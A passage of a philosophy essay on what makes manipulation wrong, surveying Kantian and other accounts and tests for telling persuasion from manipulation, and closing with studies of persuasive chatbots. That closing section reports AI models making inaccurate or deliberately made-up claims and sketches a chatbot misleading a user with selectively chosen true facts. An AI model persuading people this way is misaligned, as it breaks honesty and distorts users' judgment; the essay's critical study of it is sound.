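Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes wrongful manipulation wrong, other things being equal. She says most philosophers think they can answer without mentioning any other wrong. Many of them point to what the manipulator does to his target's reasoning. Gibert tests this idea with cases in which one person worsens another's reasoning without seriously harming him or violating any right we already think he has. If worsening someone's reasoning is wrong in itself, it should still seem wrong in these cases.

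Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to Gibert, describes many of her examples:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the high prices of the suits will make him willing to pay more for a sweater.
- A negotiator plays on the ego of the man across the table.
- A lawyer calls an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, hoping that the jury will like him.
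- A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take bad risks.
- A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity.

It seems to Gibert that none of these people does anything wrong, even in one respect. But she thinks it would be wrong for the business negotiator to bring up sensitive information about the man so that he is too ashamed to negotiate well. She concludes that manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving him more reasons, in a way that infringes some other right he has against interference. She calls this the Reductive View.

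Her cases are a problem for Renzo's argument. The basketball player needs her opponent to think and decide, and she makes his thinking go wrong so that she can win. By Renzo's reasoning, she seems to use his humanity merely as a means. If she does nothing wrong, either that reasoning is mistaken or using people merely as means is sometimes permissible, which Kant denied.

On the Reductive View, the app's designers might wrong their user by invading her privacy if they used her records to work out when she is lonely. On the duty-based definition, they would then be using her merely as a means, but only because they invaded her privacy. It is harder to find a right that the fundraiser or the colleague infringes, apart from a right not to have others play on one's guilt or pleasure in praise, which is close to the right against manipulation that Gibert denies we have.

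Parmer replies that manipulation can be wrong by default even if it is permissible in Gibert's cases. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, but boxers may do it because they have both agreed to box. In Parmer's view, people who enter a game or a negotiation similarly give up their complaint against being manipulated in it. Gibert objects that if these people had given others permission to make their reasoning worse, the negotiator would also be allowed to use the other side's shameful secret. Parmer answers that permissions are usually limited. A woman who lets a guest into her house hasn't agreed to let him destroy her property, and a man whose secret is used in a negotiation can still object that the other side has violated his privacy.

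Kantians can say that the basketball player isn't using her opponent merely as a means, since he chose to play a game in which he knows people taunt each other. This reply is especially useful to them because Kant's ban has no exceptions. If she were using him merely as a means, they couldn't say that the value of sport outweighs the wrong.

The hostage taker hasn't agreed to anything. Gibert points out that nobody owes him an apology for manipulating him, but Parmer notes that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, and locking people up is wrong by default. Kantians have a similar problem with a mugging victim who escapes by pushing one mugger into another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one solution: we don't use someone merely as a means if we use him to prevent people from being used merely as means. The police negotiator could rely on this too, since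 the hostage taker is using his hostages.

Parmer also doubts that Gibert's examples are as innocent as she thinks. Parmer points out that some scholars of negotiation say the parties should cooperate and not bluff, that American judges can exclude evidence likely to mislead a jury, and that rugby players can be penalized for faking an injury. These examples are weaker evidence than Parmer suggests, because they mostly concern deception, and we can infer little about taunting from a rule against faking an injury. Parmer would also defend the claim that the saleswoman's tactic is wrong by default in the same way as for business negotiation, but a man who came in to buy a sweater may not realize that he has entered a contest. If he hasn't agreed to one, Parmer has to say that the saleswoman wrongs him by showing him the suits first, which seems too strict.

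Parmer is more convincing about ordinary complaints. People treat "You manipulated me" as an objection in itself, and Gibert has to explain why so many of them are mistaken. Gibert discusses a case in which Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks it is ad hoc to accept that right while rejecting a right not to be manipulated.

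Gibert has a fair answer in this case, because Molly is paltering and we already have reason to think that deception is wrong. The fundraiser is a better test of her view, since he misleads nobody. If he wrongs his listener, Gibert needs to find a right he infringes and an independent reason to believe in that right, while Renzo, who rejects her view, doesn't need to do either.

### Manipulation as a social lubricant

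In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that its instances resemble one another but don't all share a defining set of features. The image of operating a person like a mechanism unites them. This image fits better when the manipulator acts on the target's inner mental processes, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, hides what he is doing, affects her in ways she doesn't want, or does something unexpected in the situation. It also matters whether he intends to influence her in this way. Since an influence can have more or fewer of these features, Cohen sees no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

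The book's first chapter, *An Elusive Concept*, describes an ordinary morning full of manipulation. A parent whose small daughter won't change out of her pajamas tells her that if she can dress faster than the parent, she is "truly a grown up". On the way out, the parent gives a grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He therefore denies that manipulation as such is even pro tanto wrong. He also thinks it isn't inherently bad, because it works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse.

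The app fits Cohen's image of a mechanism best of the four cases. It exploits the user's loneliness without her knowledge and often leaves her lonelier, though perhaps nobody intended to influence her that way. The fundraiser exploits his listener's guilt and may leave her short of rent, but he does it openly, and people expect charities to make emotional appeals. The surgeon's method is harder to notice, and patients expect doctors to inform them, but many would welcome the comfort. The colleague's compliment is much like the smile for the landlord. It makes an awkward request easier, which is the kind of thing Cohen means when he calls manipulation a lubricant.

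These verdicts seem sensible, but they don't settle whether anyone is using another person merely as a means. Cohen gives Kantians a good reason not to condemn all manipulation, but he doesn't show that they would be wrong about the app, since a practice can be harmless in general and still include cases of mere use. Kantians also won't accept that usefulness makes manipulation permissible, since lies smooth over awkward moments too, and Kant didn't think this excused them.

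Still, anyone who shares Kant's dislike of speakers who move people "like machines" has to address the parent and the landlord. The daughter may be too young to reason with about the time. The landlord loses nothing when his tenant smiles at him, and he can judge the tenant as well as before. Cohen thinks the comparison to a machine fits some cases better than others, so he could agree that it fits the landlord only loosely.

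### Manipulators who would hold back

Derek Parfit took the word "merely" more literally than Kant seems to have. On his rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as a mere tool, ignoring her well-being and moral claims, and would treat her in whatever way best served our aims. Robert Audi similarly says that a person treats someone merely as a means when she acts toward him from instrumental motives, doesn't care about any other aspect of what she is doing, and is disposed not to start caring.

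Suppose the fundraiser plays on his listener's guilt but would stop if she began to cry, and would never knowingly take her rent money. Neither Parfit nor Audi would say that he uses her merely as a means, because he limits what he will do to get a donation. The same would be true of most manipulators, since most of them have some limits.

But these accounts also imply that a borrower who makes a false promise doesn't use the lender merely as a means if he would drop his plan rather than bankrupt the lender. They therefore give us no reason to treat manipulation differently from the false promise. A philosopher who uses one of them to clear the fundraiser has to give up the false promise as an example of using someone merely as a means.

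Parfit's definition also applies to people who do nothing wrong. He imagines a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee and would treat her in whatever way suited him. The gangster buys his coffee and does her no wrong, but by Parfit's definition he treats her merely as a means. Similarly, if the app's designers regarded their user as a mere tool, by that definition they would be using her merely as a means whether they notified her at noon or at eleven at night, so the definition can't explain why the late notification is worse.

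Parfit adds that we don't use someone merely as a means if a relevant moral belief or concern guides our treatment of her in sufficiently important ways. We might meet this condition by using people only in ways they could rationally consent to, which for Parfit means ways they have sufficient reasons to accept. The fundraiser's listener may have sufficient reason to let him make her feel guilty, since a child will eat as a result. But a healthy man may also have sufficient reason to let a transplant surgeon kill him and save five patients with his organs. On this account, the surgeon might not be using him merely as a means even if the man is begging for his life. Passing the same test is therefore a weak defense of the fundraiser.

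Caring about someone doesn't rule out manipulating her, either. According to *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, some attempts to make people feel better are manipulative, and even wrong, although such attempts are a normal part of friendship. For example, a man might keep steering a grieving friend away from the subject of her mother's death because he has decided that she has been sad for long enough. He isn't using her merely as a means by Parfit's or Audi's standards, and he may not be using her at all, but she still has reason to complain.

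### Disrespect, vice and unfair terms

Her complaint may be that he doesn't respect her. Kant thought people could fail to respect someone without using her, for example by showing contempt. Perhaps manipulation is often a failure of this kind. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a failure to see others as rational beings, or "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them ...". This description fits the man with the grieving friend quite well.

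Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, or do it in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. People with the opposite vice, such as a host who lets a drunk guest drive home, interfere too little. Baron's approach suits Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. It is easy to see a fault in how she treats her relatives, even though it would be odd to say that she plans to use them.

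A vice is harder to connect with a particular wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the other person has made it clear that they are unwelcome. This person goes too far in trying to influence the other, but isn't manipulating them. The fundraiser may also have played on a listener's guilt only once, in a desperate week. Her complaint is about what he did to her, whatever he is usually like.

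Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because the manipulator sets up unfair terms of social exchange by taking more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice. She describes an administrator who catches people just before they teach a class and, looking agitated and urgent, asks them to approve something serious. One teacher eventually learns to see through this and stops agreeing on the spot. Greenspan thinks the administrator still violates the teacher's autonomy, because she picks up some of his agitation and it interferes with her thinking.

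What counts as fair depends on the relationship. A teacher may show her beginning students more enthusiasm for her subject than she feels, because motivating them is part of her job. An employee whose boss won't consider her ideas may let him think one of them was his, since the terms between them were already unfair. Greenspan's account also explains what might be wrong with the colleague's compliment. If the colleague is trading praise for a shift, she leaves the trade unstated, so the speaker can't object without seeming rude.

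On Greenspan's view, the fundraiser arranges things so that his listener will look and feel callous if she says no. This may be unfair even if she feels exactly as guilty as she should, so Greenspan avoids the question about excessive guilt that makes Renzo's and Noggle's accounts hard to apply. But Greenspan needs to say how much power over each other's choices people may fairly have, which is easier to do for a teacher and her students than for strangers on a street.

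Greenspan doesn't reject the Kantian view. She writes that manipulative tactics involve using someone only as a means to the extent that they serve optional ends the person doesn't share. She thinks appeals to autonomy and to trust support each other. If people owe one another fair terms, her unfair manipulators would also be using people merely as means under the duty-based definition.

### What the charge of use adds

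Kantians could condemn the fundraiser for disrespecting his listener without saying that he uses her merely as a means. They could also bring the charge of disrespect against people who may not be using anyone in this way, such as the friend who won't let a woman grieve, or a surgeon who steers her patient purely for his own good.

But disrespect doesn't explain what the fundraiser has in common with the borrower. A passerby who sneers at the listener for being stingy may respect her less than the fundraiser does, yet the passerby gets nothing from her, while the fundraiser gets her money by influencing her decision to give it. If we say only that the fundraiser was disrespectful, we leave out what made the comparison with a false promise seem plausible.

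The difference could also affect what the wrongdoer owes afterwards. Someone who has shown disrespect usually owes an apology, while the borrower owes the lender his money back. If the fundraiser was only disrespectful, his listener's gift was presumably still a gift, and he can apologize and keep the $100. If he used her merely as a means because her consent wasn't genuine, it is much less clear that he may keep it. The stakes are higher for the surgeon's patient, who agreed to an operation because of a soothing word. His doctor may only have been tactless, or he may never have validly agreed to the operation.

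## Tests for separating legitimate influence from manipulation

Whether the patient validly agreed to his operation depends on what makes an influence objectionable. The four views differ on whether the problem is the effect on the target's power to refuse, damage to her reasoning, a false belief or some separate wrong. Several writers have proposed tests that bear on these disagreements, based on whether the influence is hidden, whether it could still work if the target knew about it, whether it serves her own goals, and whether the influencer cares about her reasons.

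### Whether the influence is hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think hiddenness distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Unlike a robbery victim, who can explain why she handed over her wallet, a manipulated person can't fully explain what she did, because part of the explanation is a plan she doesn't know about.

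They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends set fine martinis in front of her because they don't want to feel like drunks themselves. She knows what is tempting her, and the decision is still hers. Other friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober, as she thinks she should. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that only the friends with the articles manipulate her. A Kantian will probably find this backwards. If the articles are accurate, they give her a reason she cares about, while the friends with the martinis exploit her weakness to make themselves comfortable.

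Open guilt trips are a more familiar problem for this account. In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that a person who can't resist such guilt has been coerced, while a person who can resist it but gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. But Mike didn't threaten Janice, and he pressed the bad reason on her all weekend because he knew it would work.

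Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds another objection to the hidden-influence account. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues will think of the car. If she sees what he is up to, the account implies that he hasn't manipulated her. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on what the buyer notices instead of what the salesman does, and he worries that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining manipulators. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can say that the salesman tried to manipulate her and failed, just as a liar can fail to deceive.

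That answer doesn't help when an influence works even though its target is aware of it. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favors posts that stir up emotion and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, yet comes away angrier at the media and the left. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest a possible defense of the hidden-influence account. Someone may know in general that a website is influencing her but lose sight of this while she is absorbed in it. This could be true of Marianne, but Janice can hardly lose sight of what her father is doing.

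Some nudges also work when people are told about them. Singapore's government writes to citizens and permanent residents to tell them it has enrolled them as organ donors. They can opt out, but someone who reads the letter and would rather not donate may never get around to opting out. The letter addresses the complaint that the government acted in secret, but the government still benefits from people's inertia. Cass Sunstein, who helped coin the term "nudge", asks how much a government would have to reveal for its influence not to be hidden. If it puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs, for example, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective?

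Hiddenness still matters, because people can't refuse an influence they don't know about. It seems more useful as evidence that someone had no chance to refuse than as a definition of manipulation.

### Whether it would survive disclosure

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea have revised Dowding's earlier conditions for persuasion. They argue that an influence is non-manipulative if and only if it meets two conditions. The first requires the speaker to offer reasons that she thinks support her recommendation, even if other reasons outweigh them in her own case. A recovering alcoholic can recommend a local brewery's beer as morally preferable to a large manufacturer's, although he won't drink either. An atheist who quotes scripture to her brother still fails this condition, because she doesn't think scripture supports anything.

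Dowding and Oprea call their other condition testimonial honesty. The speaker must intend to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide anything pertinent about her intentions. They apply both conditions to a letter in which the British tax office truthfully told people who owed it money that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time. The letter raised the payment rate by 4.5%. Whether it was manipulative depends partly on whether the officials responsible thought that other people's punctuality was a suitable reason to pay.

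On Dowding and Oprea's account, the reasons used to persuade someone don't have to be good. Someone who urges a friend to get vaccinated because none of his vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19 is persuading her, provided he finds this evidence convincing himself. Dowding and Oprea want their account to fit real people, who often persuade one another with poor arguments. The drawback is that a person who sincerely believes poor arguments can badly damage someone's judgment without manipulating her.

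Many nudges offer no reasons. A cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and a road agency can plant trees closer together near a bend so that drivers instinctively slow down. Dowding and Oprea count such nudges as at least mildly manipulative unless people know or can easily tell what the nudges are for. They judge how manipulative an arrangement is by imagining an honest announcement of it. The cafeteria would say that people tend to take food at eye level and that it wants them to eat well. A supermarket might have to say that it gives its eye-level shelves to the highest bidders. The more the announcement would embarrass the person making it, the more manipulative the arrangement is. They also ask whether the people affected would feel manipulated if they heard it.

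Embarrassment is an unreliable measure of manipulation. Thaler and Sunstein propose a similar rule, which forbids governments to adopt policies that they couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly. Dowding and Oprea cite the objection that some governments are comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. A fundraiser who is proud of his technique would be just as comfortable defending it. A shy man, on the other hand, might be embarrassed to say that he had bought a new shirt to impress his date, even though buying it wasn't manipulative.

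Kant proposed a disclosure test of his own. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he says that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity, meaning that announcing the plan would make it fail or inevitably lead everyone to resist it. Rebels, for example, have to keep their plans secret from the ruler they mean to overthrow. The colleague's plan to soften up the speaker with praise also seems to depend on secrecy.

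However, Kant calls this a formula of public right, which concerns the legal relations of citizens, rulers and states. He says the principle is ethical as well as legal, but his examples are all political. Because the principle covers only actions that affect other people's rights, we would first have to show that the compliment affects the speaker's rights, and Gibert would probably deny that. Kant also warns that a plan can be unjust even if the planner could announce it, because someone with enough power doesn't need to hide it. If an app's users had nowhere else to go, the company that runs it could admit to targeting lonely people and still keep nearly all of its users.

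"Would it survive disclosure?" can mean "Would the influence still work?" or "Would the target accept it?", and the answers can differ. If a woman takes her brother for a walk so that his friends can decorate his apartment for his birthday, telling him why would ruin the surprise, but he would hardly object to her silence. Marianne's posts still anger her when she knows how they work, and she may well object to them. Korsgaard's test of possible consent depends mainly on whether the influence would still work, so it can't replace asking the target what she minds.

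Another test is whether the target agreed to the influence beforehand. Someone who puts her alarm clock across the room to get herself out of bed knows that she will resent it in the morning, but her resentment doesn't show that anyone has wronged her. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson argues that manipulation doesn't reduce a person's autonomy if she consents to it, and people do hire coaches to push them into exercising. They can even agree to an influence that wouldn't work if they were told when it was happening. A man who wants to eat less might ask his wife to switch to smaller plates at some point without telling him, and she could remind him of that request if he later noticed and complained.

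Unlike an alarm clock, a coach has interests of his own. A client who lets him shame her into running a last lap hasn't agreed to let him shame her into buying ten more sessions. Her agreement has to cover his purpose and at least roughly his method, and she should be able to withdraw it. Tonya's request that Irving do "whatever it takes" is harder to rely on than an ordinary arrangement with a coach because she set no limit on what he may do and asked him in advance to ignore a change of mind.

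### Whether it serves the target's own goals

A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level might say she isn't using her customers, because most of them want to eat better and she is helping them do it. Renzo would answer that she still imposes a goal on them, even if they share it. But Kleingeld's account concerns using people for one's own ends, so it gives the manager a reasonable defense if her customers' health is her only aim.

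The defense covers fewer nudges than one might expect. Enrolling people as organ donors helps patients who need organs, the tax letter helps the treasury, and a fly painted in a urinal as a target helps keep the bathroom clean. These may be good policies, but they steer people mainly for other people's benefit. Even the cafeteria steers some customers who have thought about their health and still prefer pie. With those customers, the manager is promoting her own idea of what is good for them.

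Critics such as Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that nudges can undermine people's control over their own deliberation. Some defenders answer that a large enough gain in welfare can make up for a loss of autonomy. Dowding and Oprea would let the people affected decide how to weigh the two, and they expect the average American voter to weigh them differently from the average Swede. Anyone who thinks manipulation is only pro tanto wrong can accept such a trade-off, but a Kantian who has concluded that a nudge uses people merely as means cannot, because benefits don't justify breaking Kant's ban.

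Mark White argues that manipulation by businesses is less bad than manipulation by governments, partly because businesses aren't being paternalistic and customers expect it of them. A Kantian should find this strange, because a store that arranges its shelves for profit is using its customers more plainly than a cafeteria that arranges its shelves for its customers' health. Dowding and Oprea think we should judge governments and businesses by the same standard, and they point out that manipulation is still manipulation when its targets get better at resisting it.

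Benefit is a less useful test of whether an influence is manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk note that flattery early in a romance may harm nobody, while coercion typically goes against people's interests without being manipulation. So even if the manager's good intentions show that she isn't using her customers, she may still be manipulating them.

Defenders of nudges also point out that something has to go at eye level, just as a doctor has to put one figure first even if she gives both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's subway example already answers this defense, and ballots suggest that people can choose the order at random instead. Voters who know little about the candidates tend to favor names near the top. A party in power that listed its own candidates first couldn't excuse itself by saying that some name has to come first, because it could have drawn lots.

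A surgeon can tell her patient both the survival rate and the death rate and ask what he makes of them. In one framing experiment, people who saw both figures still leaned toward surgery, so perhaps no presentation is neutral. But she can avoid choosing a wording because it pushes him toward one option. If she uses the wording that patients understand best, and says more about the risk when she sees that he has been reassured into ignoring it, he has little to complain about.

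It also helps to ask what a nudge would replace. If a supermarket already sells space on its eye-level shelves, reserving some of it for healthy food may leave shoppers less manipulated than before. Dowding and Oprea think a manipulative nudge should be acceptable, other things being equal, if it replaces a more manipulative arrangement. This rule is sensible for governments, but it doesn't excuse a surgeon who could easily have chosen her words better.

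### Whether the influencer cares about her reasons

The reply to the defense about framing depends on why the surgeon chose her words. Klenk's account of manipulation centers on this kind of question. On his definition, one person aims to manipulate another if and only if he wants her to do, think or feel something, uses some method to bring this about, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons she has for it. A car salesman who believes that a customer needs a new car still acts manipulatively if he appeals to her pride and would have done so whether or not this showed her why she needs one.

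Klenk originally called this "carelessness" but uses "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy. Iago plots very carefully to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, but he doesn't care whether Othello sees any genuine reason for what he goes on to do.

On Klenk's account, a person can manipulate without intending to mislead. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A liar wants his listener to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator doesn't care whether his target reasons well or badly. Renzo's definition, by contrast, requires the manipulator to aim at making his target reason badly.

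Whether an appeal to fear is manipulative depends on whether the speaker uses it to help the listener understand a reason. Suppose a doctor shows a smoker a video of a man struggling to breathe, because the smoker has never taken in how unpleasant lung disease would be. The doctor would stop using the video if she found that it frightened patients without helping them understand the disease. Now suppose a man who sells burglar alarms describes a violent break-in to an elderly customer because frightened people sign faster. His story is true, and burglaries may be common on her street, but he would tell it even if they were rare.

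The philosopher Moti Gorin also focuses on the influencer's motives. According to Jongepier and Klenk, he describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, and wins office by giving them good arguments for protecting it. He thinks she manipulates them, even though she doesn't make their reasoning worse. On his view, manipulators violate at least one of several norms, one of which requires someone who influences others to be motivated by their reasonable ends.

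The politician's voters have a complaint if she plans to drop her environmental promises once she is in office, because she has concealed something they needed to know. If she will do everything she promised, it is hard to say what they could complain about, since they have good arguments, true beliefs and the policy they wanted. Some Kantians may still object that she regards them only as a source of votes. But Parfit's gangster did his barista no wrong, and perhaps the politician's attitude is harmless in the same way.

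Klenk's own account also counts a lot of ordinary behavior as manipulation. He accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and that many ordinary sales are manipulative because the seller doesn't aim to show buyers what reasons they have to buy. Consider a baker who lets the smell of fresh bread drift into the street, but would happily use an artificial smell if it sold as much. On Klenk's definition he is manipulative even though the smell is real and people can learn something true about the bread from it. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. But it means that a Kantian can't infer from someone's indifference that he is using people merely as means.

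Someone can also care about reasons and still influence people illegitimately. A robber wants his victim to see the reason his threat gives her, so we also need to ask about consent. For a Kantian, indifference to reasons matters most when it leads someone to use a method that clouds another person's judgment. Someone who does this, like the app's reckless designers, may be failing to treat the other person's rational agency as an end, even without meaning to make her reason badly.

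### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to the surgeon, the fundraiser, the colleague and the app.

| Test | Surgeon | Fundraiser | Colleague | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | Probably, since the patient hears the word but not why she chose it | No | Yes, if the praise seems spontaneous | Yes |
| Would it still work if disclosed? | Perhaps, since the word may still comfort him | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps, since she would still be lonely |
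| Would the target object? | Some patients would, and others would be grateful | Probably, if she thinks her guilt was excessive | Perhaps mildly | Probably |
| Did the target agree beforehand? | No, unless he asked for gentle wording | No | No | To notifications, but not to this timing |
| Does it serve the target's own goals? | Yes, if she wants only his recovery | Only if she wants to help | No | Not if she usually ends up lonelier |
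| Did the influencer care about revealing reasons? | No | It depends on why he chose the story | No, since praise is no reason to take a shift | No, if the designers would keep any timing that worked |

The app does badly on most of these tests. The notification might still bring its user back if she knew about the timing, but that wouldn't justify it, because she might open the app and still resent what the company is doing. The designers could easily fix the problem by explaining what the notifications are for and letting her choose when they arrive. If she picked eleven o'clock because she wanted company then, the notification would be much like an alarm she had set herself.

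The surgeon's aims seem acceptable, but her method seems objectionable. Whether she is acting acceptably could depend largely on what her patient wants. If he had said, "I'm terrified, so please put it as gently as you can," she would be following his wishes, provided that she still made sure he understood the risk. Without such a request, she is guessing, perhaps correctly, that he would rather feel calm than weigh the odds as carefully as he can, when she could ask him.

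The colleague's compliment would probably fail if she disclosed her reason for it, yet the speaker might only laugh if he found out. People who care most about whether an influence depends on ignorance will judge her more harshly than people who care whether he would mind. His likely reaction seems the better guide here because only one shift is at stake. Klenk would say that she acts manipulatively either way, but he could add that the manipulation hardly matters.

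The fundraiser hides nothing, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would clear him. Dowding and Oprea would ask whether he thinks the guilt he arouses is a suitable reason to give, and Klenk would ask whether he chose the story to show his listener why the child needs help. Under the last two tests, a sincere fundraiser and a cynical one could tell the same story in the same words and deserve different verdicts. This is reasonable if we want to know whom to blame, but less helpful for deciding whether the listener's gift was valid, because she could have known the same facts and felt just as guilty with either man.

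## AI systems that persuade

Chatbots can now make the fundraiser's appeal too, and they can do it better than professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which either an AI system or a person tried to persuade someone by text. The researchers recruited 6,923 participants online and didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person.

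In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade people with information. On average, they changed people's ratings more than any group of human persuaders did.

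| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, so the AI systems' lead of 4.6 points is large. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written didn't significantly improve their results. The lead disappeared only when the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' pace. Without that limit, the systems answered with about 294 words in under a second, while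 the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, competed to raise donations against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. Claude was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. Participants gave real money, but because they had at most £1 at stake, the result is little evidence of whether a chatbot could persuade someone to give away her rent.

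The effects also faded. In follow-ups five to ten months after the policy experiments, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Whether true claims did the persuading

If the AI systems had won by lying, Kant's argument about the false promise would already cover the people who used them to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims with an automated tool. An AI system writing at full speed made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while one held to the debaters' pace made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims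 persuaded people too. Participants were also bad at spotting inaccurate claims. Their impression that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was inaccurate.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with a control group. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3 points. Two techniques that draw on psychology did worse than this simple instruction: recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a style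 of conversation that campaigners developed for talking with voters on their doorsteps.

Telling the models to use facts and evidence was the most effective strategy and the one that sounds most like rational persuasion, but it often made them less accurate. They seemed to run out of good facts when they had to keep producing them. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under the other strategies and only 62% under this one.

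But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In one part of the study, the researchers told a model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims than it did under the usual instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims wasn't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

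Neither study tested an AI system limited to verified claims, so we don't have an effect size for persuasion with the truth alone. But a system that stuck to the truth would probably keep much of its persuasive effect if it could find enough true things to say.

People often worry that AI systems will find each person's particular weakness. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this. Participants debated either GPT-4 or a human, and their opponent sometimes had personal information about them. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters. Without it, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). In the much larger 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring a model's arguments to the listener and found an average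 gain of only 0.43 points. Style may also matter less than people expect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

These experiments gave the models details such as a participant's age, politics and stated reasons for an opinion. A company that knows when its user is lonely has more to exploit, so the results don't show that exploiting personal weaknesses is ineffective. But they suggest that a chatbot can persuade without exploiting such weaknesses, and that the harder cases for a Kantian will involve large numbers of relevant facts.

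### Five facts out of ten

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its shopping street to cars, and a resident wants to know if this would help the shops. She starts out thinking it is as likely as not. Ten independent facts bear on the question. Five each double the odds that the closure would help, and the other five each halve them.

If she learns all ten facts, she multiplies the odds by 2 five times and divides them by 2 five times. The odds are still 1 to 1, so she should still think the chance is 50%. Now suppose a chatbot gives her only the five favorable facts, all of them true. If she treats them as though nobody had selected them, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

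Leaving things out isn't always deception, since nobody can mention everything. On the traditional definition, an omission is deceptive only if someone intends the resident to form a false belief. She may well believe that the five facts are a fair sample of the evidence, and whoever set up the chatbot may be counting on that. If so, he is deceiving her with true statements. Her conclusion about the shops might be correct, but she is mistaken about how well the evidence supports it. Kant attributes a similar mistake to people who are persuaded without good grounds.

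Now suppose the chatbot first tells her that it will give only facts in favor of closing the street. This removes the deception, but how much it helps her depends on what else she knows. If she knows that there are ten equally weighty facts and that she has heard all the favorable ones, she can work out that the other five count against the claim and return to 50% without reading them. If she guesses that the chatbot has left out only three, she will divide 32 by 8 and get odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

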